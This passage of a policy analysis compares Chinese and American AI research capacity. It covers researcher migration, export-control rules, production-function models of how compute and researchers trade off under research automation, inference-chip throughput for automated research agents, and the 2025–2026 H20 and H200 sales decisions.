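For years the US government has restricted visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions involved in China's military-civil fusion strategy, which joins civilian and military technology. Ma wants the government to repeal the order from Donald Trump's first term that bars some of these students. The current administration has also made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to Chinese institutions.

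Carnegie attributes the higher number of graduates staying in China to both visa restrictions and better jobs at home. The survey can't separate the two. It also can't show the effect of anything that changed in 2026, since the conference took place in December 2025.

Chinese companies are recruiting harder. Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* describes a Beijing headhunter who flew to California after Meta announced layoffs in April 2026. Some of the headhunter's clients had agreed to match or exceed Silicon Valley pay. Headhunters counted more than 30 senior researchers who had moved from the United States to China within a year, up from fewer than ten the year before, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026). They include Wu Yonghui, who left Google DeepMind for ByteDance, and Tencent's Yao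 Shunyu. Headhunters profit from the impression that everyone is moving, and 30 people is few compared with the number of Chinese researchers still in the United States. Even so, a few people who have run projects at the leading American companies could save a Chinese laboratory many failed experiments.

According to The Economist, 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. China has had much less success attracting researchers of other nationalities, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. In Carnegie's sample, just 118 of the 4,174 authors working in China had earned their first degree elsewhere.

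Beijing has also made it harder for some people to leave. The Business Times' *归国者* cites a Wall Street Journal report that, since early 2025, the authorities have advised leading AI experts not to visit the United States. The start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore in July 2025. After reports that Meta might buy it, Chinese regulators investigated and reportedly barred its chief executive and chief scientist from leaving China. The regulators objected that the company had taken 40 core technical staff and their data abroad. InfoCom describes new rules that allow the government to bar citizens from leaving for months or years if their breaches of Chinese export controls threaten industrial or technological security.

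These limits can also make the chip shortage worse. Another company, MiroMind, had obtained work visas in Japan and Singapore for some of its Chinese researchers so they could use computing capacity there. Such arrangements became politically sensitive after the Manus case, and in March 2026 regulators warned MiroMind too. Ma thinks good opportunities keep researchers in a country better than restrictions do. Researchers abroad might well hesitate to return to China if it could be hard to leave again.

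### What automation would take over first

ARI divides the most important technical staff into research scientists, who come up with new methods; research engineers, who build the software for experiments; data-centre engineers; and product engineers, who turn models into applications. Automation will affect these jobs at different times. OpenAI's agents already write much of the code and monitor most experiments successfully, but do very little high-level planning. Research engineers and junior programmers are therefore likely to lose their scarcity value well before the scientists who decide what to test.

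This would hurt China's position more than America's, because China's lead is largest among students and new graduates. Suppose that two-thirds of a laboratory's work is coding and running experiments, for which China has 3.4 times as many people as America, and one-third is choosing and interpreting experiments, for which it has 1.2 times as many. Weighted by work, China's lead is about 2.7 to one. If AI does all the coding and runs all the experiments in both countries, the lead falls to 1.2 to one. The split is invented and graduates are only a rough stand-in for research engineers, but any similar split gives a similar result.

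Some companies say AI has reduced the number of software engineers they need. ARI says this could lower demand for junior engineers and make rare talent more valuable, though the juniors might move to other useful work. China seems to have plenty of such work. Its human resources ministry has estimated a shortage of more than five million AI specialists, so automation could fill gaps as well as displace people, if there are enough chips to run it.

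China's advantage in young people would also take time to produce leading researchers. The Economist calculates that if the trend of the past decade continues, China could have twice as many top researchers as the United States by 2028. But leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by that same year. If they are right, China would reach its largest lead in researchers just as researchers were becoming less important. If full automation takes until the late 2030s, China would have a decade or more to benefit from its researchers.

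### The engineers who make chips and build data centres

China's other engineers could keep their value for longer. Making more chips requires people who can build lithography machines, tune hundreds of manufacturing steps and find out why a batch failed. Running the chips requires power stations, grid connections and cooling. An AI system can suggest a change to a manufacturing step within minutes, but somebody still has to process the wafers and measure the result. A model trained on public text also lacks much of the necessary knowledge, because companies keep it secret or technicians learn it on the job.

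Automation might even make these engineers more valuable. If half the chips on each wafer work, raising that share to 60% yields 20% more chips from the same machines. Once chips can run automated researchers as well as chatbots, those extra chips also add to the country's research workforce. A Chinese process engineer could then contribute more to AI research by improving chip production than by becoming an AI researcher.

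Counts of AI researchers are almost useless for measuring this group, since few NeurIPS authors could repair a lithography machine. China's lead of more than three to one in science and engineering graduates is more relevant, but most of those graduates will never work on chips. New graduates also can't replace people with decades of experience at ASML or at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's best chips. Low and colleagues expect China to need until the late 2030s to produce its own EUV machines commercially, which suggests that having more graduates isn't enough.

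Some evidence suggests that China attracts hardware engineers who might once have stayed in California. Will Wang left Apple's watch team in 2018 and later founded a smart-glasses company in Shenzhen. He says in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* that he would have needed to be in Silicon Valley to lead in AI, but that hardware requires being "in the heart of hardware". He makes consumer devices, though, and experience with glasses doesn't transfer easily to chip factories.

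Data-centre engineering falls in between. ARI's definition of the field covers power supply, cooling, recovery from failures and the low-level code that lets thousands of chips work together. AI could take over much of the coding fairly early, but the physical work would remain. ARI thinks the systems these engineers design increasingly limit how fast AI can grow, but says there is too little data to compare the two countries' workforces.

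### Whether AI will speed up chipmaking too

AI could automate these engineers' work as well. Chip design would probably come first, because engineers describe circuits in code and test them in simulations, much as programmers test software. Better AI could also find patterns in factory measurements, predict faults and choose which settings to try next. If it did all this well enough, the country with the better models and more chips to run them would gain first, and China's supply of engineers would be less of an advantage here too.

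A faster design process would be of limited help to China, however, because its main difficulty is manufacturing advanced chips. Suppose that three-quarters of the time needed to improve a manufacturing step is spent processing and measuring test wafers, and the rest on analysis. Even if AI made the analysis instantaneous, progress would be only a third faster, by Amdahl's law. AI could achieve more by reducing the number of tests, but choosing which ones to skip would require data from real factories.

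Chinese companies have some of what they need to try this. Alibaba develops both models and chips, and has presented what it calls the most powerful AI chip in China. That doesn't show that AI helped design the chip. Luong's Guangdong factory is a more direct example of AI improving production, but inspecting products is much easier than developing a new chipmaking process. Stronger evidence would be a Chinese chipmaker using AI to raise its yield, or bring a new process into production, substantially faster than before. Automation would then be loosening China's compute limit while reducing the value of Chinese AI researchers.

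## How far researchers can stand in for compute

Suppose the United States has five times as much compute as China, and China has four times as many researchers. The first figure is the AI Futures Project's estimate, which is near the middle of the published range. The second is the largest advantage in talent that the project grants China for the sake of argument. Which country's research goes faster depends on how many researchers it takes to make up for a missing chip. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs.

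### A formula for research

The simplest version is a power law:

progress = C^a × L^(1 − a)

Progress is the speed at which a country improves its algorithms. C is its experiment compute, and L is its research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how much each gets done. The exponent a, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters. If a is 0.5, quadrupling either compute or the number of researchers doubles progress. The two exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles progress.

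In the AI Futures Project's model, a thousandfold increase in talent makes research go 25 times as fast. Assuming the power law holds over that whole range, 1,000^(1 − a) = 25, so the exponent on labour, 1 − a, is about 0.47 and the exponent on compute, a, is about 0.53.

### Where the 25-fold figure comes from

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine a company whose automated researchers are as good as its best human ones, 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. Multiplying the two gives 900, hence the rough figure of a thousand.

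Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how much progress would speed up if researchers worked 30 times as fast with the same total compute. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median estimate was that they would work at 60% of their current pace with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies uses more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. At 30 times the speed, researchers would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work, so progress would be about seven times as fast (30 × 22%).

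They guessed that having 30 times as many researchers would triple that, and that making every researcher as good as the best would multiply it by another 2.5. They then roughly halved the total because copies of one model share the same blind spots. The result was 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

A second method gave 24. It started from the estimate of five current and former employees of leading AI companies, who thought that 30 fast copies of every colleague would speed up overall progress about fivefold. Both methods use the same figure of 2.5 for quality, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. A third method, which multiplied separate guesses about each possible time-saver, gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. They have since published a new model and acknowledge that the old forecast relied heavily on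 intuition.

### From 1.2 to one to five to one

With these exponents, America's extra compute is worth a factor of 5^0.53, or about 2.36, and China's extra researchers are worth 4^0.47, or about 1.91. The United States therefore leads by about 1.2 to one, because China's extra researchers make up for most of its shortfall in compute.

If AI does all the research labour, each country's labour is proportional to its compute. The United States then has five times as much of both inputs and makes progress five times as fast. This illustrates the amplification claim, since the same chips gave it a lead of only 1.2 to one before automation.

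The starting point is very sensitive to the exponent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, each input's exponent equals its share of research spending. The paper cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, which suggests an exponent on labour below 0.47.

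| Basis for the exponent | Exponent on labour | Lead before automation | Gain to the US from automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the talent gives 8 times the speed | 0.30 | US, 2.0 to 1 | 2.5-fold |
| Salaries are a third of costs | 0.33 | US, 1.8 to 1 | 2.7-fold |
| 1,000 times the talent gives 25 times the speed | 0.47 | US, 1.2 to 1 | 4-fold |
| 1,000 times the talent gives 139 times the speed | 0.71 | China, 1.7 to 1 | 8.5-fold |

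Before automation, China would be ahead if having a thousand times as much talent made research more than about 41 times faster. The more researchers matter now, the more the United States gains when chips can replace them.

The jump to five to one also depends on the rule that doubling both inputs doubles progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures suggest that progress would less than double. If a tenth of the compute gives 40% of the pace, the exponent on compute is 0.40, and if 30 times as many researchers triple the pace, the exponent on extra researchers is 0.32. The two exponents add up to 0.72. With them, the American lead is still 1.2 to one before automation, but 3.2 to one afterwards instead of five to one.

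### The elasticity of substitution

The power law assumes that a laboratory can always make up for less compute with enough extra labour. A more general formula lets that vary:

progress = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here C and L are multiples of their present levels, and a is the weight on compute. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. ρ (rho) is σ rewritten in a form that suits the formula.

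When σ is 1, the formula becomes the power law. Above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a laboratory can keep speeding up by adding either. Below 1, they are complements, so fixed compute limits a laboratory's pace however many researchers it adds. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute, which is ARI's weakest-input rule.

In every version, five times as much of both inputs gives five times the progress. So if AI does all the labour and both countries use their chips equally well, the American lead is five to one whatever the elasticity σ is. The elasticity does affect how large the lead was before automation and how much automation speeds up research in both countries.

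### When automation amplifies nothing

In the extreme case where σ is zero, the United States leads by five to one both before and after automation if both countries already have more researchers than their chips can support. If both instead have more chips than their researchers can use, China leads by four to one before automation, and the United States leads by five to one after it.

The more likely case is mixed, with China short of chips and American companies somewhat short of people. Suppose Chinese chips can support 10 units of research and American chips 50, but America has only enough researchers for 30. Automation then raises the American lead from 3:1 to 5:1. All of the gain comes from relieving America's shortage of researchers, so the amplification claim is strongest if American laboratories have chips that their staff can't use well. The AI Futures Project believes that laboratories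 already have more good ideas than they have compute to test, which counts against that condition.

Amplification is also weaker if extra copies of an automated researcher soon stop helping. METR tested this by paying for increasing amounts of agent work on one task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People cost more at first, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns fell more slowly. The agent result comes from a single run on one task, and better models may level off only at higher spending.

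If most research is like that, Chinese and American laboratories can each run as many automated researchers as they can use, and they differ only in experiment compute. Under the power law, a fivefold lead in experiment compute alone gives a 2.4-to-one lead in research. That lead would return to five to one if the useful number of automated researchers grew with the number of experiments, because the laboratory with more experiments could then keep more of them busy.

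### One stock of chips, two uses

A chip that is running an automated researcher isn't running an experiment. Let M be the number of chips a country uses for research, s the share that runs automated researchers, and k how many researchers' work one chip can do. Without any human researchers,

progress = [(1 − s) × M]^a × [k × s × M]^(1 − a)

Progress is fastest when the share of research chips used to run AI researchers equals the exponent on labour, so a laboratory should use about 47% of those chips to run researchers and 53% to run their experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that their imaginary company runs 200,000 copies of its AI on 5% of its compute. That split would give the company less than half the fastest pace possible under the power law. Either the company should run far more copies, or the power law overstates what so many copies could add.

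Human researchers affect how a country divides its chips between automated research and experiments, because each person who does the work leaves a chip free for experiments. Suppose the United States has 10,000 research chips and 1,000 researchers, while China has 2,000 chips and 4,000 researchers. If chips can't do any research, the American lead is 1.2 to one. If each chip can do one researcher's work, the lead is 2.0 to one. China would still run no automated researchers at that point, because it already has more people than it needs for 2,000 chips. Once each chip can do the work of ten researchers, the lead reaches 4.2 to one. China's advantage in people fades gradually as models become more capable and need less compute to run.

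The limited evidence on how companies divide their chips suggests that experiments still get most of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Later work found similar proportions at Chinese companies. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it must have started below 1%. Nobody outside the company knows what the share is now, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a recent model of automated research, leaves the question of how best to divide compute to future work.

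### Estimating the elasticity from company data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu compared the ratio of wages to compute prices with research compute per employee. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that decade. If companies responded by using much more compute per person, the two inputs look like substitutes.

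By this method σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so researchers and compute replace each other easily.

But a useful experiment gets bigger as the leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts "frontier experiments", meaning research compute divided by the compute of the largest training runs. Each operation got cheaper, but a frontier experiment needed so many more operations that its price rose faster than wages. In this version σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace frontier experiments at all.

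The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on one press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they admit that it could make the second estimate "badly wrong". Their headcounts include sales and operations staff as well as researchers.

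The first estimate is also less stable than they suggest. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the two inputs mild complements. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Both authors later worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls these findings inconclusive.

### Do experiments set a speed limit?

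Epoch AI has argued that compute could stop a software explosion early. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, and if AI research were similar, a fixed stock of chips would soon hold it back. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, calculates the ceilings that various elasticities would imply if compute and labour had equal weight. The last column of the table follows from the same formula.

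| σ | ρ | Ceiling on pace with unlimited labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times | 10 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times | 18 times |
| 1 | 0 | None | 32 times |

Davidson thinks AI research belongs near the bottom of this table, with ρ between −0.2 and 0. The AI Futures Project's 25-fold figure corresponds to a ρ in that range.

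One of Davidson's reasons is that the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold in the manufacturing studies, while automation could change it a thousandfold or more. The studies also measured the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, companies reorganise to make better use of whatever is plentiful, and estimates of σ rise. That might take a factory decades, but Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise their work within days or weeks. This seems optimistic, since the researchers would have to learn from experiments which new way of working was better.

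He also replies that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

Sceptics answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms don't make more of those experiments possible. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. If these experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero for frontier experiments, but weaker evidence about a country whose largest runs stop growing, because the largest runs grew throughout those ten years.

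Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. He doesn't believe that unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could shrink experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every program. He bases this judgement on conversations with researchers, and concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. His strongest reply, by his own rough ranking, is that AI can be improved in several ways, such as learning from small experiments, designing better ones or building better software around a model, and only one of them has to work without much more compute. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

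Of these routes, better judgement is the most likely to help China. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which a factor of 3.25 came from choosing better experiments. With the exponents above, China's researchers would need to get only about 2.4 times as much progress from the same inputs to cancel a fivefold lead in compute. But the survey compares a company of top performers with an ordinary one, and nobody has shown that Chinese and American laboratories differ by nearly that much.

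### When the loop sustains itself

The formulas so far give each country's pace at one moment. A faster pace turns into a growing lead only if better AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this can happen with a fixed stock of chips if σ is 1 or more. If σ is below 1, discoveries would have to make later discoveries so much easier that human researchers alone would have set off explosive progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

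Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ. They ask how much a better model raises research productivity, measuring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually gives about 1% more efficiency.
2. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to the index.
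3. Progress therefore speeds itself up only if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9%, though they think even this is probably too high and expect it to rise as models improve. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when coding agents had no clear effect on productivity. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded.

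The threshold is uncertain too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that a 1% increase in research effort raises efficiency by 1.2% to 1.9%, depending on the field. If those figures are comparable, the threshold falls to between 8% and 13%, so 9% might already be enough.

METR found in November that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but Anthropic has been adding chips and people, so the finding doesn't show whether progress would keep accelerating without more of them. Below the threshold at which acceleration sustains itself, the United States has to keep adding chips faster than China to stay equally far ahead in research effort. Above it, the side that is ahead could pull away even if neither side added chips, as long as its discoveries didn't leak.

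### Methods that work only at large scale

All these formulas treat a better algorithm as equally useful to everyone. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others (2025) which found that most algorithmic progress so far has helped large training runs more than small ones. To show what this could mean, they give an extreme example:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. A laboratory with too little compute gets nothing from further improvements in A. If both countries have excellent algorithms and the United States has five times the training compute, its models score 25 times as high, where the usual formula, A × T, would give five times. Under these conditions, even a Chinese laboratory that learned every American method would fall further behind than its chips alone suggest.

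The same paper includes a reply that supports the Chinese argument from scarcity. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their employers kept moving to larger runs. A laboratory that expected its compute to stay limited would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do, though no one knows how much there is to find.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data are too unreliable for further modelling to resolve the dispute. The ideal test would be to randomly vary research teams' staff and compute and compare their progress, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the staff with AI agents or, cheaper still, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the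 compute, or both. The answers would be most useful if they came from managers in both China and the United States, because the two countries may be short of different things.

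## Inference chips for automated researchers and the H20 and H200 decisions

The export controls mainly limit a chip's arithmetic speed, which is often a poor predictor of how many automated researchers it can run. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, is too slow at arithmetic to be much use for training a leading model, but it can generate text at least as fast as the banned H100.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

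An automated researcher begins a task by reading instructions, code and logs. The model can process all of this text at once. The chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory on thousands of tokens, so it spends most of its time multiplying, and its arithmetic speed determines how long the reading takes.

Writing is slower because each token depends on the one before it. Suppose a model uses 40 billion parameters for each token and stores each in one byte. To write a token, the chip has to fetch 40 gigabytes from memory and do about 80 billion operations. An H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes (trillion bytes) a second, so the fetching takes 12 milliseconds. It can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on one-byte numbers, so the arithmetic takes 0.04 milliseconds and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

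Companies reduce this waste by having a chip generate text for many users or agents at once. The chip then fetches each parameter once and uses it for one token in every conversation. In this example, an H100 would spend as long multiplying as fetching when it handled about 300 conversations, while an H20 would need fewer than 40.

But each conversation also has its own stored intermediate results, called the key-value cache, which the chip has to reread for every new token. Other conversations can't share this cache, and for an agent on a long task it can run to several gigabytes. Generating text for such agents can therefore remain limited by memory bandwidth even when many of them share a chip.

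### Recounting the H20

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The small training experiment that takes three and a half days on an H100 would take more than three weeks on an H20. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s before April 2025. Their combined arithmetic speed equals about 224,000 H100e.

Memory bandwidth gives a very different total. The commonly quoted specifications are 4.0 terabytes a second for the H20 and 3.35 for the standard server version of the H100, so

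1,495,352 × 4.0 / 3.35 ≈ 1.8 million

That is eight times as many. ChinaTalk calls the H20 "arguably more powerful" than the H100 for inference, and IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) makes the same claim without that qualifier.

Using the higher figure for the H20 would raise ChinaTalk's total for China from 2.8 million to about 4.4 million and cut the American lead from about sixfold to fourfold. This assumes that bandwidth and arithmetic speed rise roughly together in most other chips, as they do in Nvidia's flagship models.

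The higher figure is too generous, though, because it only measures writing. Automated researchers also have to read, and the H20 is slow at that.

### Researchers per 100,000 chips

A rough estimate of how many automated researchers 100,000 chips could run needs several assumptions:

- The model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, one byte each. This fits Liang Wenfeng's remark that China's best models use tens of billions.
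- Each parameter that a chip fetches serves eight agents on average, so each token's share of the fetching is five gigabytes. The agent's own cache adds another five.
- An agent reads ten new tokens for every token it writes. The chip keeps its results for older text and doesn't process that text again.
- Chips achieve half their peak bandwidth when writing and half their peak arithmetic speed when reading.
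- An agent writes ten tokens a second on average, day and night, or about 860,000 a day.

On an H20, writing one token then takes 10 gigabytes ÷ 2,000 gigabytes a second, or 5 milliseconds. Reading ten tokens takes 800 billion operations ÷ 1.5 × 10¹⁴ a second, or 5.3 milliseconds. Together these take 10.3 milliseconds, so the chip writes about 97 tokens a second, enough for nearly ten agents.

The table repeats the calculation for two other chips and for a model that uses 800 billion parameters per token, Liang's figure for the largest models. The H200 is an H100 with faster memory, at 4.8 terabytes a second.

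| 100,000 chips | Agents, 40 billion parameters per token | Agents, 800 billion parameters per token |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 970,000 | 60,000 |
| H100 | 1.5 million | 130,000 |
| H200 | 2.0 million | 170,000 |

With the smaller model, an H20 is equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100, so China's 1.5 million H20s are equivalent to about a million H100s. With the larger model, an H20 is equivalent to half an H100. The H20 outperforms the H100 only if agents read fewer than about two new tokens for each one they write. China could get more from its H20s by using them for writing and faster chips for reading.

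These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of several in either direction. The totals would rise if each parameter served 16 agents instead of eight, or if agents needed half as many tokens, and would fall if agents read much more than they wrote. The totals also don't measure the quality of the copies, and a million copies of a mediocre model might miss what a thousand copies of a better one would find.

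Even so, a shortage of chips to run agents is probably not the main constraint on Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's busiest internal platform runs about 30,000 agents at a time. On the assumptions above, running that many copies of the larger model would take about 48,000 H20s, or 3% of those in China. Chinese companies need most of their H20s for customers, but they could probably spare 3%.

Training the larger model would be much harder, and so would testing the agents' ideas. For those tasks, all the H20s in China are equivalent to at most 224,000 H100s.

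### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 after October 2023, when Washington tightened its export limits on chips' arithmetic speed. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20 by requiring a licence. Three months later, it assured Nvidia that sales could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

By October 2025, according to IFP, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives. IFP thought they might also be trying to get the US to allow sales of a better chip. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". He argued that China was too short of chips to turn any down.

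A better chip soon became available. On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Commerce Department published the rule on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption that the department would refuse a licence with case-by-case review, both for the H200 and for similar chips such as AMD's MI325X. Financial Express lists the conditions:

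- The exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use.
- Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- Eligible H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China face a 25% tariff.

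The department showed Nvidia a draft of these conditions in early 2026, and Nvidia collected suggested edits from two of the intended buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that it isn't clear whether the department adopted any of the edits.

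By May 2026 the US government had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 H200 chips each. But Nvidia had not delivered any chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The companies had held back after guidance from the Chinese government, which reportedly worried that chips routed through American territory could contain hidden vulnerabilities.

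The House Foreign Affairs Committee later released licensing records that show approvals for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to export. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) says 150,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent and its subsidiaries, twice the limit reported in May.

Few of these chips reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In early November, about 600,000 were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several large internet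 companies had received about 10,000 each.

Together, those 600,000 chips have about a third of the arithmetic speed of all the AI chips already in China. Chinese companies wanted them. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

CNA also cites a July report that Beijing might allow imports of fewer than 200,000 H200s for training and wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference. This division is sensible because an H200 has more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed but only 20% more memory bandwidth, so it helps most with work limited by arithmetic speed. In automated research, that would mean using H200s for experiments and Chinese chips to run the agents.

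### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, which include the H20 and H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. IFP cites a price of $40,000 to $55,000 for an H200 in 2025. At $40,000 each, the quarter's sales would equal 60,000 H200s, about 2% of the compute that ChinaTalk thinks China can use. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $24 billion at the same price, so Nvidia had probably not recorded most of them as sales to China that quarter.

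Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing's import restrictions or pressure from Washington could explain it. The Commerce Department had filed its rule on remote access the day before, and lawmakers had been questioning Nvidia's sales to China. Nvidia stopped selling without a new ban, and both the H20 and the H200 were still eligible for licences, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

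At President Trump's behest, Huang returned as chief executive 11 days after resigning. On 30 November Nvidia announced limits on the types and quantities of chips it would export. It will also require some foreign data centres to use software that verifies where their chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. By early December it had not announced that shipments to China would resume.

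### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang still wants to sell chips to China. In written remarks to lawmakers on 1 December, he repeated that a ban would spur China's own chipmakers and said the United States can't "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". According to the Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he argues that Chinese companies will keep relying on American technology if they can buy from Nvidia, and that Huawei will have less of an opening to develop competing products. He accepts that national security requires some limits.

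Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial services company Gavekal, compares this strategy to a drug dealer's. He says Nvidia wants to get China hooked, and "then once they're hooked up, we have power over them".

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the United States can't get China "addicted" to American chips because China is determined to develop its own anyway. He argued that this will take China many years, and that American chips would give it "a big boost during that time".

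IFP replies that selling American chips takes customers from Huawei only if Huawei has chips left to sell, and IFP thinks Huawei can't make enough even for its home market. Beijing can also create demand for Chinese chips by banning American ones from some uses, no matter how many Nvidia is allowed to sell.

Events in 2026 mostly support these replies. Beijing kept out hundreds of thousands of chips that its companies wanted and tried to reserve inference for Chinese suppliers. A government willing to do that is unlikely to let its AI industry become dependent on Nvidia. Washington's influence would also be limited to future sales and support, because it can't recall chips that are already in Chinese data centres.

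The same events count against another of the critics' expectations. IFP predicted that Beijing's restrictions would be short-lived or reduced in scope if it cared about keeping up in AI, and McGuire thought they were a bargaining ploy. Yet Beijing restricted the H200 for most of a year after Washington approved it. Beijing might be holding out for the newer Blackwell chips, but it seems at least as likely that it wants to support Chinese chipmakers, even if that hurts its AI laboratories somewhat.

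Huang's argument may be stronger in the long run. Once Chinese companies can make plenty of good chips, competition from Nvidia would reduce their sales, and engineers used to Nvidia's software might be slow to switch. But the extra compute helps Chinese laboratories as soon as the chips arrive. If automation decides the contest by 2028, most of the harm to the United States from these sales would come before much of the benefit.

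### How much compute would sales add?

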